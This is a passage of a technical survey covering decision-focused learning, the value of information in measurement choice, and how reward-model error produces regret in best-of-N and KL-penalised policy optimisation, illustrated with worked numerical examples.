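Cutting regret by a factor of ten takes 100 times as much data in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

In the smooth case, the chosen quantity is nearly always slightly wrong, but this loses little value because the value curve is flat at its peak. If θ is 2 and the estimate is 2.2, the regret is 0.02. With two options, an error of 0.2 either changes nothing or leads to the worse option being chosen, in which case the regret is the whole difference in value between them, which could be 0.19.

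The 1/√M rate also assumes the worst case. For any fixed difference between two options, mistakes soon become so rare that regret falls much faster than 1/M. Worst-case regret falls more slowly because the difference that produces the most regret gets smaller as the data improve. Over many such choices, with differences spread smoothly around zero, average regret falls as 1/M. This is because only differences of around a standard error or less carry much risk, and both the share of such choices and the loss from each mistake shrink as 1/√M.

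Hu and colleagues give an example of this. Someone picks one of two actions for each value of a feature between −1 and 1, and the model's only unknown is the point at which the better action changes. An error in estimating this point causes wrong choices only between the true and estimated points, and average regret is half the squared error. With noise variance σ² and n observations, average regret is σ²/(2n). They also prove that without a limit on how common near-ties are, no method can guarantee that regret shrinks faster than 1/√n.

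These rates describe the part of regret that comes from noise. If the model is wrong, regret can remain even with unlimited data, as in the surgery example.

### Scoring a prediction by the decision it causes

Lower prediction error doesn't always mean lower regret, so one might fit a model to minimise regret directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) proposed a loss function for this in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. Their SPO loss is the true cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, minus the true cost of the best decision.

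Suppose two roads lead to the same place and take 10 and 12 minutes, and a driver picks the one a model predicts will be faster. One model predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes. Its errors are only 1.5 and 1 minutes, but the driver takes the second road and loses 2 minutes, so the SPO loss is 2. Another model predicts 20 and 30 minutes. Its errors are 10 and 18 minutes, but the driver takes the first road, so the SPO loss is 0.

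The same thing can happen when fitting a model to data. Elmachtoub and Grigas generated 20 observations in which the travel times on two roads are nonlinear functions of a feature, then fitted a straight line to each road's times. The lines with the smallest squared error followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so the driver would take the slower road for a range of feature values. The lines with the smallest SPO loss fitted the data badly, but they led to no wrong choices on the 20 observations because they crossed in the right place. Many other pairs of lines would have done equally well, and the predicted times would be useless for estimating how long a trip takes.

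SPO loss is hard to minimise. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the decision switches. Training methods that improve a model in small steps get no direction from it. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother upper bound, SPO+. For two roads it reduces to

SPO+ loss = max(0, D − 2P)

where D is the true time saved by the faster road and P is the predicted saving. In the example D is 2. The first model predicts a saving of −0.5 and gets a loss of 3, while the second predicts 10 and gets 0. A model that predicted a saving of 0.5 would lead to the right choice but still get a loss of 1, which pushes training away from near-ties.

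The shape of the set of possible decisions also affects how small the excess SPO+ loss must be to guarantee a given regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) shows that when the set has flat sides and corners, the best decision can jump from one corner to another, and halving the guaranteed regret requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. When the set is suitably rounded, the best decision moves gradually, and halving the excess loss is enough.

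Fitting a model to predict outcomes can lead to better decisions than fitting it for the decision itself. In the example with one unknown switching point, Hu and colleagues found that regret fell roughly as 1/n with ordinary least squares, but only as about 1/n^0.67 when they fitted the model to minimise the loss from its decisions. Least squares uses the size of every outcome to locate the switching point. The decision-focused fit can't distinguish between switching points that lie between the same two neighbouring observations, because they all give the same decisions on the data.

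That example assumes that the model is correct. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, compared the two approaches as the model moves away from the truth. Maximum likelihood does better when the model is nearly right, and decision-focused fitting does better when it is clearly wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) adds a third approach, which drops the model and picks the decision with the best average result on the data. This third approach does best when the model's error is large relative to the noise, followed by decision-focused fitting and then maximum likelihood. The choice of loss therefore depends on whether noise or a wrong model is the bigger problem, and a developer may not know which.

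### When a learned function can't be maximised

Both kinds of fitting need data that show which decisions are good. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proved that data can be good enough to learn a function accurately almost everywhere without showing where it is high.

Their main result concerns coverage functions. Suppose a company can pay k out of n people to advertise a product. Each person reaches certain customers, each customer has a value, and a group is worth the total value of the customers that at least one member reaches. The company sees the exact values of a sample of groups drawn from some distribution. The number of groups in the sample is polynomial in n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

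A polynomial number of samples is enough to approximate a coverage function to any accuracy short of perfect, such as 99%, on most groups from the same distribution. Coverage functions are also easy to optimise for someone who can ask for the value of any group. Repeatedly adding the person who raises the total most yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

With samples alone, no such guarantee is possible. Whatever distribution the samples come from, Balkanski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fraction of the best value larger than

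2^(−a√(log n))

for some constant a > 0. This falls to zero as n grows, though more slowly than any power of 1/n. The result allows unlimited computing time and noiseless data, and it holds even if the company knows which customers each person reaches and lacks only the customers' values.

In the proof, a small share of the people are in teams of k. The members of one team, the good one, reach mostly different customers. In the other teams, members' audiences overlap heavily, so a whole team is worth little more than a few of its members. One or two people look equally valuable whichever team they come from. The remaining people are "masking" members, and a large enough group of them reaches every customer.

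Because the division into teams is random, smaller sampled groups almost always include only a few people from each team, and these groups' values are the same whichever team is good. Larger groups include enough masking members to reach everyone. The company may learn from the samples who belongs to which team, but not which team is good, so it can only guess. A model that treats all teams alike would be accurate on almost every sampled group but would badly underestimate the best group. This underestimate is the error on option b in the regret bound above. The dose example of Bastani and colleagues had the other error, an overestimate of option c.

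So even without noise, accuracy on the distribution that supplied the data doesn't guarantee a good optimum. But this is a worst-case result about one class of functions, and it doesn't show that optimising a learned objective usually fails. Balkanski and colleagues also give methods that come close to the best value when each item adds a fixed amount, or when a group is worth as much as its best single item. The second method works even though the samples may not be enough to recover the whole function. If other items never reduce an item's contribution by more than 20%, samples are enough to reach about 64% of the best value. The proof of the worst-case result relies on functions where contributions shrink by much more than that.

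The theorem also concerns finding the best of all possible groups. Matching the best group in the sample is trivial when the values are exact, because the company can choose that group. Best-of-N also has a narrower goal than the task in the theorem, since it chooses only among responses that the base policy produces. The company in the theorem cannot choose which groups it sees. If it could, it could test each team in turn and find the good one.

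## Which measurements are worth buying when only the decision matters?

Someone choosing which measurements to pay for needs to know what each is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the standard answer in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961): a measurement is worth how much it is expected to improve the decision. It is worth nothing if no possible result would change the choice, however much it would reveal about the options.

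### Perfect and sample information

Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company's beliefs about the well's value follow a normal distribution with mean $10 million and standard deviation $20 million. Not drilling is worth zero. With no further information the company should drill, although it has a 31% chance of losing money.

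With perfect information, the company would know the well's exact value before deciding whether to drill. This would change the decision only if the well would lose money, and the company would then avoid the whole loss. Averaged over all cases, the saving is $3.96 million. This is also the expected regret of drilling now, because regret equals the loss if the well loses money and is zero otherwise.

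For any two options, let m be the expected difference between their true values, given everything known so far, and let s be the standard deviation of that difference. If the difference follows a normal distribution, then

value of perfect information = sφ(m/s) − |m|Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the well, this is 20 × 0.3521 − 10 × 0.3085 = 3.96.

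Real studies provide sample information, which is limited and noisy. The oil company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million, and its geophysicist expects the results to have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. The survey would shift the company's estimate of that value by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million. Putting 10 in place of s in the formula gives a value of about $0.8 million for the survey, or 21% of the value of perfect information. Bickel thus shows that the survey is not worth its price, even though perfect information would be worth almost twice that price. The survey would need a correlation above 0.7 to be worth buying. A correlation of 0.5 would make it worth half as much as perfect information only if the company had started out indifferent between drilling and not drilling.

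The value of perfect information is easier to calculate than the value of a real study, and it sets an upper limit on what any study is worth. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this limit to decide when to stop a medical trial. If perfect information would be worth less than the cost of continuing, the researchers can stop without calculating the value of data from the next batch of patients.

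The formula doesn't apply directly when there are more than two options. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) derived a version for three options in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, but they doubt that a general formula exists for more than three, so analysts usually simulate. In a trial of three inhaler treatments with 449 patients, the estimated value of perfect information was $1,019 per patient using the new formula and $976 using simulation.

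*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) adds a measure for decisions that depend on several unknowns. For example, a policy to cut traffic pollution may depend on the current level of pollution, the share that comes from traffic, and the effect of pollution on strokes. The value of partial perfect information is the expected gain from learning just one of these exactly, so it indicates where research could help most. Jackson and colleagues also multiply the value per person by the number of people the decision will affect, and choose the study size that maximises value minus cost.

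### Three pairs

The formula often disagrees with intuition about what to measure. Consider three separate choices, each between two options:

| Pair | m | s | Chance that the current choice is wrong | Average loss when it is wrong | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 31% | 0.06 | 0.020 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | 0.04% | 0.39 | 0.0002 |

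Pair B is the one to buy a measurement for, because its current choice is wrong fairly often and a mistake there does a lot of harm. It is least clear which option is better in pair A, but the two are so close that choosing wrongly makes little difference. Pair C has the widest uncertainty, and the difference could easily be 3 or 7, but the same option is better either way.

Someone who only wanted to estimate the differences would rank the pairs differently. For estimation problems, Jackson and colleagues measure the benefit of research by how much it reduces variance. Perfect information would reduce the variance by 2.25 for C, 1 for B and 0.01 for A, so C would rank first.

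The ranking also depends on how often each choice arises. If people faced choice A five times as often as choice B, perfect information about A would be worth more than perfect information about B, by a ratio of 0.099 to 0.083.

Noise makes the contrast between A and B sharper. Suppose each measurement of a difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The values are then:

| Pair | 1 measurement | 10 measurements | 100 measurements | Perfect information |
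|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0000 | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The first measurement of B provides 30% of the value of perfect information, and measurements after the tenth add little. A single measurement of A is far too noisy to overturn even a slight preference, and most of the value comes after the tenth. If each measurement costs 0.001, ten measurements of B cost 0.010 and return 0.072, while a hundred measurements of A cost 0.1 and return 0.01.

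### Spreading a budget over many options

Ranking and selection is the study of how to find the best of many options through noisy measurements. One widely used method, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), divides a fixed number of simulation runs among competing designs. It aims to maximise the probability of picking the best design. Suppose option i trails the current leader by δᵢ, and a single measurement of it has noise σᵢ. Each option other than the leader gets a number of measurements nᵢ proportional to (σᵢ/δᵢ)². The leader gets

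n_leader = σ_leader × √(sum of nᵢ²/σᵢ² over the other options)

because every comparison involves it.

Take four options with equal noise, where the second, third and fourth trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4. The three trailing options get measurements in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/16, and the leader's share on the same scale is √(1 + 1/16 + 1/256), or 1.03. A budget of 1,000 measurements then splits as follows:

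| Option | Gap behind leader | OCBA | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 440 | 250 |
| Second | 1 | 426 | 250 |
| Third | 2 | 107 | 250 |
| Fourth | 4 | 27 | 250 |

If each measurement has a noise of 5, the chance of picking the wrong option is about 1.3% with the equal split and at most 0.2% with OCBA. This calculation uses the true gaps, which nobody knows at the start. In practice, analysts measure every option a few times, estimate the gaps, and update the allocation as results arrive.

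Maximising the probability of picking the best option can waste money when the top two options are nearly tied. If the second option were only 0.01 worse than the first, OCBA would spend almost the whole budget on those two. The estimated difference between them would still have a standard error of 0.32, and picking the wrong one would lose only 0.01. Some versions of the method therefore minimise expected regret instead.

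The knowledge gradient is a method that uses the value of information directly. At each step, it measures the option for which one more measurement has the highest value. If beliefs about the options are independent, measuring one option moves only that option's estimate, so the two-option formula applies: m is the gap between this option and the best of the others, and s becomes the standard deviation of the shift that the measurement would cause. Suppose three options have these estimates, and each measurement has a noise of 1:

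| Option | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Value of one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0.03 |

The knowledge gradient measures option 2. Option 1 looks best, but one more measurement would hardly move its estimate. Option 3 is the most uncertain, but it is too far behind to have much chance of winning.

Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, study a more general problem, in which measurements differ in cost and noise, and measuring one item can also provide information about others. Finding the best plan is intractable, so the usual approach is greedy. The program calculates each measurement's value minus its cost, makes the best measurement, updates its beliefs, and repeats until no measurement is worth its cost. With thousands of items, these calculations can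 cost more than the measurements. Tolpin and Shimony therefore use the same formula to decide when to recalculate a value, doing so only when a change in it is likely enough to affect which measurement comes next. In their tests on a standard optimisation problem and on tuning a classifier, this greatly reduced computation and made the final choice only slightly worse.

### When one measurement is worth nothing but two are valuable

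Greedy methods can stop too early. Suppose one of two responses, A or B, has a true reward exactly 1 higher than the other, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference label picks the better response 73% of the time, so if the first label favours A, A is better with probability 0.73.

One more label is worth nothing. If it favours A, the choice stays the same. If it favours B, the evidence is balanced, and switching to B gains nothing on average. But two more labels are worth buying together. There is a 20% chance that both favour B, and B would then be better with probability 0.73. Switching would gain 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average, so the pair is worth 0.09. A greedy buyer, who values labels one at a time, would buy neither because the first has no value on its own.

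One remedy is to value several measurements as a block. Tolpin and Shimony describe a "blinkered" scheme that considers sequences of measurements of the same type. This would solve the problem with the labels, but it can miss the value of combining different measurements. Suppose a machine earns 1 if both of its parts are sound and loses 2 otherwise, and each part is sound with probability 0.5. Running the machine loses 1.25 on average. Even if a test shows that one part is sound, running the machine loses 0.5 on average, so the owner should leave it off. Testing either part alone is therefore worth nothing, however often the owner repeats the test. Testing both is worth 0.25, because a quarter of the time the owner learns that the machine will earn 1.

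### Data that settle a linear program

Another way to avoid valuing measurements one at a time is to ask which set of them would settle the decision. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, answer this for linear programs, which minimise a total, such as the length of a route, that is linear in the quantities chosen, subject to linear constraints. The planner doesn't know the coefficients in this total, such as the length of each road, but knows a set of values they could take. Each measurement reveals one coefficient, or a weighted sum of several, without error. The planner has to choose all the measurements before seeing any results.

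Bennouna and colleagues call a dataset sufficient if it identifies the best decision whatever the true costs are. They prove that a dataset is sufficient only if the measurements, together with the planner's prior knowledge, determine the difference in cost between any two decisions that could each turn out to be best.

Suppose every route to work crosses the same bridge and then follows one of three roads:

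| Part of the route | Possible time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Bridge | 5–20 |
| Northern road | 8–12 |
| Middle road | 9–13 |
| Southern road | 20–30 |

The bridge has the widest range, but it adds the same time to every route. The southern road is never the fastest. Only the northern and middle routes could be best, so the planner needs just one number, the northern time minus the middle time. If a survey measures one road at a time, the planner needs two surveys. If the planner already knows that the two times add up to 21 minutes, one survey is enough, because the planner can calculate the other time from it.

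A planner who could wait for each result before ordering the next survey would sometimes need fewer surveys. If the first survey shows that the northern road takes 8.5 minutes, the middle road can't be faster, and the second survey is unnecessary. Bennouna and colleagues focus on cases where waiting is impractical, such as planning a new subway line, where each engineering study takes months.

They also apply the theorem to hiring 20 people from 100 candidates, where an interview reveals a candidate's exact value. A model based on grades and years of experience predicts each value to within a known margin of error. The method skips interviews for candidates who are sure to be hired or rejected. As the margin of error grows over four settings, the number of interviews rises from 8 to 24, 31 and 52. With a limit on hires from each experience group, the numbers are 8, 28, 43 and 70. The limit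 reduces the number of possible decisions but makes more comparisons between candidates matter.

These results assume exact measurements. An earlier version of the paper, *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025), proves that a sufficient dataset still leads to an optimal decision if the noise is small enough. How small depends on the true travel times. If the northern and middle roads take 10 and 10.1 minutes, errors of 0.06 minutes in opposite directions can reverse the choice. The definition of a sufficient dataset also treats choosing a road that is 0.1 minutes slower than the best as just as much a failure as choosing one that is 10 minutes slower. Bennouna and colleagues leave open how to find a nearly optimal decision with less data.

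### Buying labels near a change of decision

Many applications involve making the same kind of decision in different contexts, using a model that predicts the costs from each context's features. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing which contexts to label. A label is a full set of observed costs, such as the travel times on all roads at a given hour. The rule is to buy a label only if the predicted costs are close to a point where the best decision changes.

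The distance to a tie is the size of the smallest change in the predicted costs that would produce one. If a model predicts 10 and 12 minutes for two roads, the smallest such change adds one minute to the first and takes one from the second, so the distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the prediction error is smaller than this distance, the model already makes the same choice as a perfect prediction would, and a label can't improve the decision in that context.

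The program first labels every context in a short warm-up period. It then works through batches that double in size. After each batch, it updates the model and lowers the distance from a tie within which it buys labels. The number of labels saved depends on how rare near-ties are. Suppose the share of contexts within a distance r of a tie is at most proportional to r^κ, for some κ below 4. When the model minimises the SPO loss directly, the expected number of labels for T contexts grows no faster than T^(1−κ/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With κ = 1, this is T^0.75. The upper bound on excess loss still falls at the same rate as if the program had labelled all T contexts.

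Training on the SPO loss is rarely practical, and skipping labels is harder to justify with the losses that people use instead. A label far from any tie can't change the decision in its own context, but it can still improve the model's predictions elsewhere. Liu, Grigas and colleagues must therefore assume that the contexts near ties are informative enough about the whole model, and they construct an example where this holds for squared error. To reach a given accuracy with 95% probability, their rule needs at most 10,225 labels, while ordinary least squares needs at least 19,962, but the guarantee for their rule requires screening 268 million unlabelled contexts.

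The rule performed well in simulations with far fewer contexts. In a pricing problem with three products, it surveyed an average of 1,050 of 2,247 customers. With the SPO+ loss, its average regret was 0.018, compared with 0.160 for a model trained on the same number of customers without selection. With squared error, regret was 3.10 with selection and 2.49 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

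On a small road network, ordinary training had 62 times the regret of the selective rule after 3,000 labels, but on a larger network it had only 1.85 times as much. In the small network's simulation, 97% of contexts came from groups with a clear best route, so ordinary training used most of its labels on easy cases. In the larger network's simulation, the share was 85%. The simulations also differed in other ways, but a rule that skips easy cases should help most when there are many of them.

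A pair's distance to a tie does not measure the value of information from labelling it. Among pairs A, B and C, a rule based only on this distance would select A first, because its expected difference is closest to zero. Labelling A first can still make sense when all contexts share one model, because a label near a tie then helps to locate the point where the best decision changes. This improves decisions in other contexts, including some where a mistake would do more harm.

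### What these methods take for granted

All of these methods start from a known set of options, so they don't count the value of a measurement that leads someone to think of a new one. The LessWrong post *Value of Information* points out that in choosing a career, for example, working out the options is probably harder than picking one of them.

The methods also rely on a trusted statistical model, or at least a set of possibilities that is sure to contain the truth, and the results can be very sensitive to that choice. If the standard deviation for pair C were 3 instead of 1.5, perfect information would be worth 0.06 instead of 0.0002, about 350 times as much, and C would rank above A. An analyst who is overconfident about C will therefore see no reason to collect the data that could correct the mistake. If the model is wrong, even free information can make decisions worse on average, as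 in Dominitz and Manski's surgery example. This can't happen with a correct model, because the decision-maker could always ignore the information.

The third assumption is that the buyer knows in advance what each measurement will be informative about and how noisy it will be, and that neither changes as the data accumulate. In the oil example, the geophysicist took the survey's correlation of 0.5 with the well's value from results in similar areas. If the correlation at the new site were 0.3, the survey would be worth about $0.1 million instead of $0.8 million.

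## How does a reward model's error become a loss in the optimised policy?

A reward model's average error depends on which responses it is averaged over, and optimisation changes those responses, whereas the oil company's survey was equally accurate whatever the company decided to do. The same reward model can have a small root-mean-square error ε on the base policy's responses and a much larger one on the optimised policy's. The increase depends on how strongly the optimised policy favours responses that the base policy rarely produces.

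### The coverage coefficient

For each response, let w be its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The coverage coefficient C is the average of w over the optimised policy's responses. It equals 1 if the two policies are identical, and a larger C means worse coverage. In the earlier example, the base policy gives a common response 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and the rare one scores 2 points higher. C is 2.4 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 2, and it approaches 10 as the optimised policy approaches always giving the rare response.

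C limits how much the average error can grow. To average anything over the optimised policy's responses, one can average over the base policy's responses and weight each by w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

average |error| under the optimised policy = base average of (w × |error|) ≤ √(base average of w²) × ε = √C × ε

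The last step holds because averaging w² over base responses is the same as averaging w over the optimised policy's responses, which gives C.

With ε = 0.1, the average error is therefore at most 0.2 if C = 4 and at most 1.0 if C = 100. Both limits are attainable. For the second, suppose the reward model overrates 1% of the base policy's responses by 1 point and scores the rest exactly. Then ε is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. A policy that produces only the overrated responses makes each of them 100 times as probable as under the base policy, so C is 100 and the average error is 1.0.

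A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small C, because the divergence averages the logarithm of w. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1% and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C is 101.

For best-of-N, C is at most N, because the method can return a response only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of this is at most N times the response's base probability. The average error under best-of-N is therefore at most √N × ε. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the limit on C. When ties and repeats are rare, the exact value of C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

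### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's responses has a true reward of −2 and an estimated reward of 5. The other responses have true rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them exactly. The squared error is 7² = 49 on one response in 1,000 and zero elsewhere, so ε is √0.049, or about 0.22, and the reward model looks good by this measure.

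To find the true reward under best-of-N, start with the chance that none of the N draws is a bad response, which is 0.999ᴺ. In that case best-of-N picks the truly best draw, whose average reward is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. If there is at least one bad response among the draws, it almost certainly wins, because a standard normal variable exceeds 5 less than once in three million draws. The true reward is then −2. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

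- N = 10: 0.990 × 1.54 − 0.010 × 2 = 1.50
- N = 100: 0.905 × 2.51 − 0.095 × 2 = 2.08
- N = 1,000: 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 2 = −0.07

True reward peaks at about 2.09 near N = 80. By N = 1,000, best-of-N does slightly worse than picking a response at random, even though the average estimated reward has risen from 1.57 at N = 10 to 4.35.

It helps to compare this reward model with one that has the same ε but spreads its error evenly, as independent Gaussian noise on every response. The earlier formula for noisy estimates gives the last column:

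| N | Average error, rare mistake | Limit, √N × ε | True reward, rare mistake | True reward, even noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 2.21 | 2.08 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.43 | 7.00 | −0.07 | 3.16 |

At N = 10, the two reward models produce equally good responses. At N = 1,000, one is nearly useless and the other is almost as good as the true reward. This gap comes from the tails of their error distributions, which ε does not describe. The Gaussian model could not produce the rise and fall that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their human ratings, but this example does.

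At N = 1,000 the average error is 63% of the Cauchy–Schwarz limit. The limit is loose at small N because best-of-10 rarely draws the bad response. It is nearly tight when overrated responses make up about 1/N of the base policy's output, because N draws are then just enough to include one.

### A limit for every method

Overrated responses are only half of the problem, because a reward model can also underrate the best ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method can avoid the resulting loss. They measure regret against a comparator policy, which is any policy with a high true reward, and let C be the comparator's coverage coefficient. For any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible, there is a case with error ε in which

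regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²) = ¼ × √C × ε

The method may draw as many samples as it likes and may use the base policy's probabilities as well as the estimated rewards.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose the reward model gives every response the same score, but an unknown 1% of the base policy's output is truly 1 point better. Again, ε is 0.1. A comparator that produces only the better responses has C = 100 and gains a full point. No method can tell which 1% is better, so any method gains only 0.01 when averaged over the possibilities. Its regret is 0.99, and only a better reward model, not more computation, would reduce it.

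### Best-of-N

If a policy has at least as high an estimated reward as the comparator, its regret is at most the comparator's average underestimate plus its own average overestimate. This is the earlier bound for single options, averaged over responses. Best-of-N need not meet the condition when N is small, because its draws may not include anything as good as the comparator's responses. Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-N therefore has an additional term that falls as N grows. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then apart from constant factors, and once N is sufficiently large compared with C,

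regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √N × ε

The second term is the loss from selecting overrated responses. With R = 1, C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.84 at N = 100, 0.37 at N = 600 and 1.01 at N = 10,000. These values omit the constants, so they show only the shape of the curve.

At the best N, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms, whereas the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N closes this gap. In some cases, any method that draws only N samples has a regret of about 1/N, because it misses rare good responses. In others, best-of-N has a regret of about √N × ε. For ε = 0.001, the two regrets are equal at N = 100, where each is 0.01, or ten times ε, and changing N in either direction increases one of them. The problem arises because N controls both how widely best-of-N searches and how heavily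 it relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues also give a more cautious algorithm that separates the two and reaches the lower limit up to a constant factor.

Best-of-N does much better if no response is much more probable under the comparator than under the base policy. Let C∞ be the largest value of w for the comparator. If N is slightly larger than C∞, the regret of best-of-N is at most about √C∞ × ε, which is again proportional to ε. Mathematics questions with a single correct answer can meet this condition. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, a comparator that produces only the base policy's correct responses makes each of them ten times as probable, so C and C∞ are both 10. For open-ended writing, a few excellent responses might be thousands of times as probable under a good comparator, and C∞ could be far larger than C.

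Sriraman and Block object to measuring the loss in units of reward, since developers observe only comparisons, not true rewards. They instead measure performance by the win rate, which is how often a response beats one from the base policy, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks two base-policy responses. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare responses with extreme rewards, which barely affect a win rate.

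Too large an N still lowers the win rate. In the one-in-1,000 example, it is about 90% at N = 10 and N = 100 but 38% at N = 1,000. Win rates also don't measure how much worse the losing response is, so a disastrous response counts the same as one slightly worse than its rival. Sriraman and Block's result is therefore more reassuring for chat responses of similar quality than for cases where a few responses could do serious damage.

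### What happened in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry. They used four reward models and several small language models, drew about 20,000 responses to each question, and resampled from these to simulate different values of N. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

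With the smallest reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with N and then fell, while estimated reward continued to rise. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base policy at N = 8,192:

| Base policy | Smallest reward model | Gemma-based | Llama-based (3B) | Largest reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
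| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | 22.5 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | 11.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than a single random response for every base policy. With the other three reward models, best-of-8,192 was better, and for some pairs of policy and reward model, accuracy never fell as N grew. So a large N does not always cause overoptimisation. The loss depends on the reward model's errors on the responses found with a large N.

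These experiments don't test the ε^(2/3) rate. Because each answer was either right or wrong, C and C∞ were equal for the ideal policy, and the theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in that case. The results agree with this. Sriraman and Block point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than Huang and colleagues' more complicated algorithm, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

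### Optimisation with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, regret is the difference in true reward minus the penalty between the ideal policy and the optimised policy. The ideal policy is the one that training on the true reward would produce at the same β.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error

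These results assume that training reaches the exact optimum. The variance is an average over some chosen distribution, such as the base policy's responses. The coverage factor is the largest ratio by which any response becomes more probable, relative to that distribution, under the optimised policy, the ideal policy, or a policy trained on any weighted average of the estimated and true rewards. This factor is never smaller than C, because it is a maximum and C is an average. The bound uses the variance instead of the mean square because adding the same amount to every score leaves the policy unchanged.

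The proof has three steps:

1. The regret equals the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the ideal one, divided by β.
2. Imagine changing the reward gradually from the estimated to the true one, which moves the policy from the optimised to the ideal. The regret equals β/2 times a weighted average of the error variance under the policies along the way.
3. Under each of these policies, the error variance is at most the coverage factor times the variance under the chosen distribution.

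Response A from earlier has an estimated reward of 2.1 and a true reward of 1.2, and response B has 1.8 and 1.6. Suppose the base policy produces each half of the time. Best-of-N picks A whenever both are in the sample, and loses 0.4 in true reward. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the ideal policy produces B 60% of the time and the optimised policy produces it 43% of the time. The regret is only 0.061, which is about half the variance of the errors under the base policy (the errors are 0.9 and 0.2, and their variance is 0.1225). If both errors were half as large, the regret would be 0.015, about a quarter as much.

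### Why the loss is quadratic

The loss is quadratic in the reward error because the error has two effects that multiply each other. It moves the policy away from the ideal, and it makes the new policy look better than it is. In the example, the average error is 0.60 under the optimised policy and 0.48 under the ideal one. The 0.48 common to both cancels, and the regret is about half of the remaining 0.12. If the reward errors were half as large, the policy would move about half as far and lose half as much true reward per unit of movement, so the regret would be about a quarter as large.

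The Cauchy–Schwarz bound does not capture this cancellation because it limits the average error under each policy separately. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain that earlier work analysed KL-regularised training this way and so found only linear bounds. When a method picks the response with the highest score, there may be nothing to cancel, because a tiny error can switch the choice between two very different responses, and the policy's movement does not shrink with the error. This is the earlier contrast between choosing one of two options and choosing a quantity.

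The difference matters for how many labels a developer needs. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, quote a linear bound for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The squared error in that bound falls as 1/M, where M is the number of labels. If a reward model's ε² falls at the same rate and coverage stays fixed, the results compare as follows:

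| Case | Regret proportional to | Labels needed to cut regret to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound | ε | 100 times as many |
| Best-of-N at the best N, worst case | ε^(2/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| KL penalty, fixed moderate β | ε² | 10 times as many |

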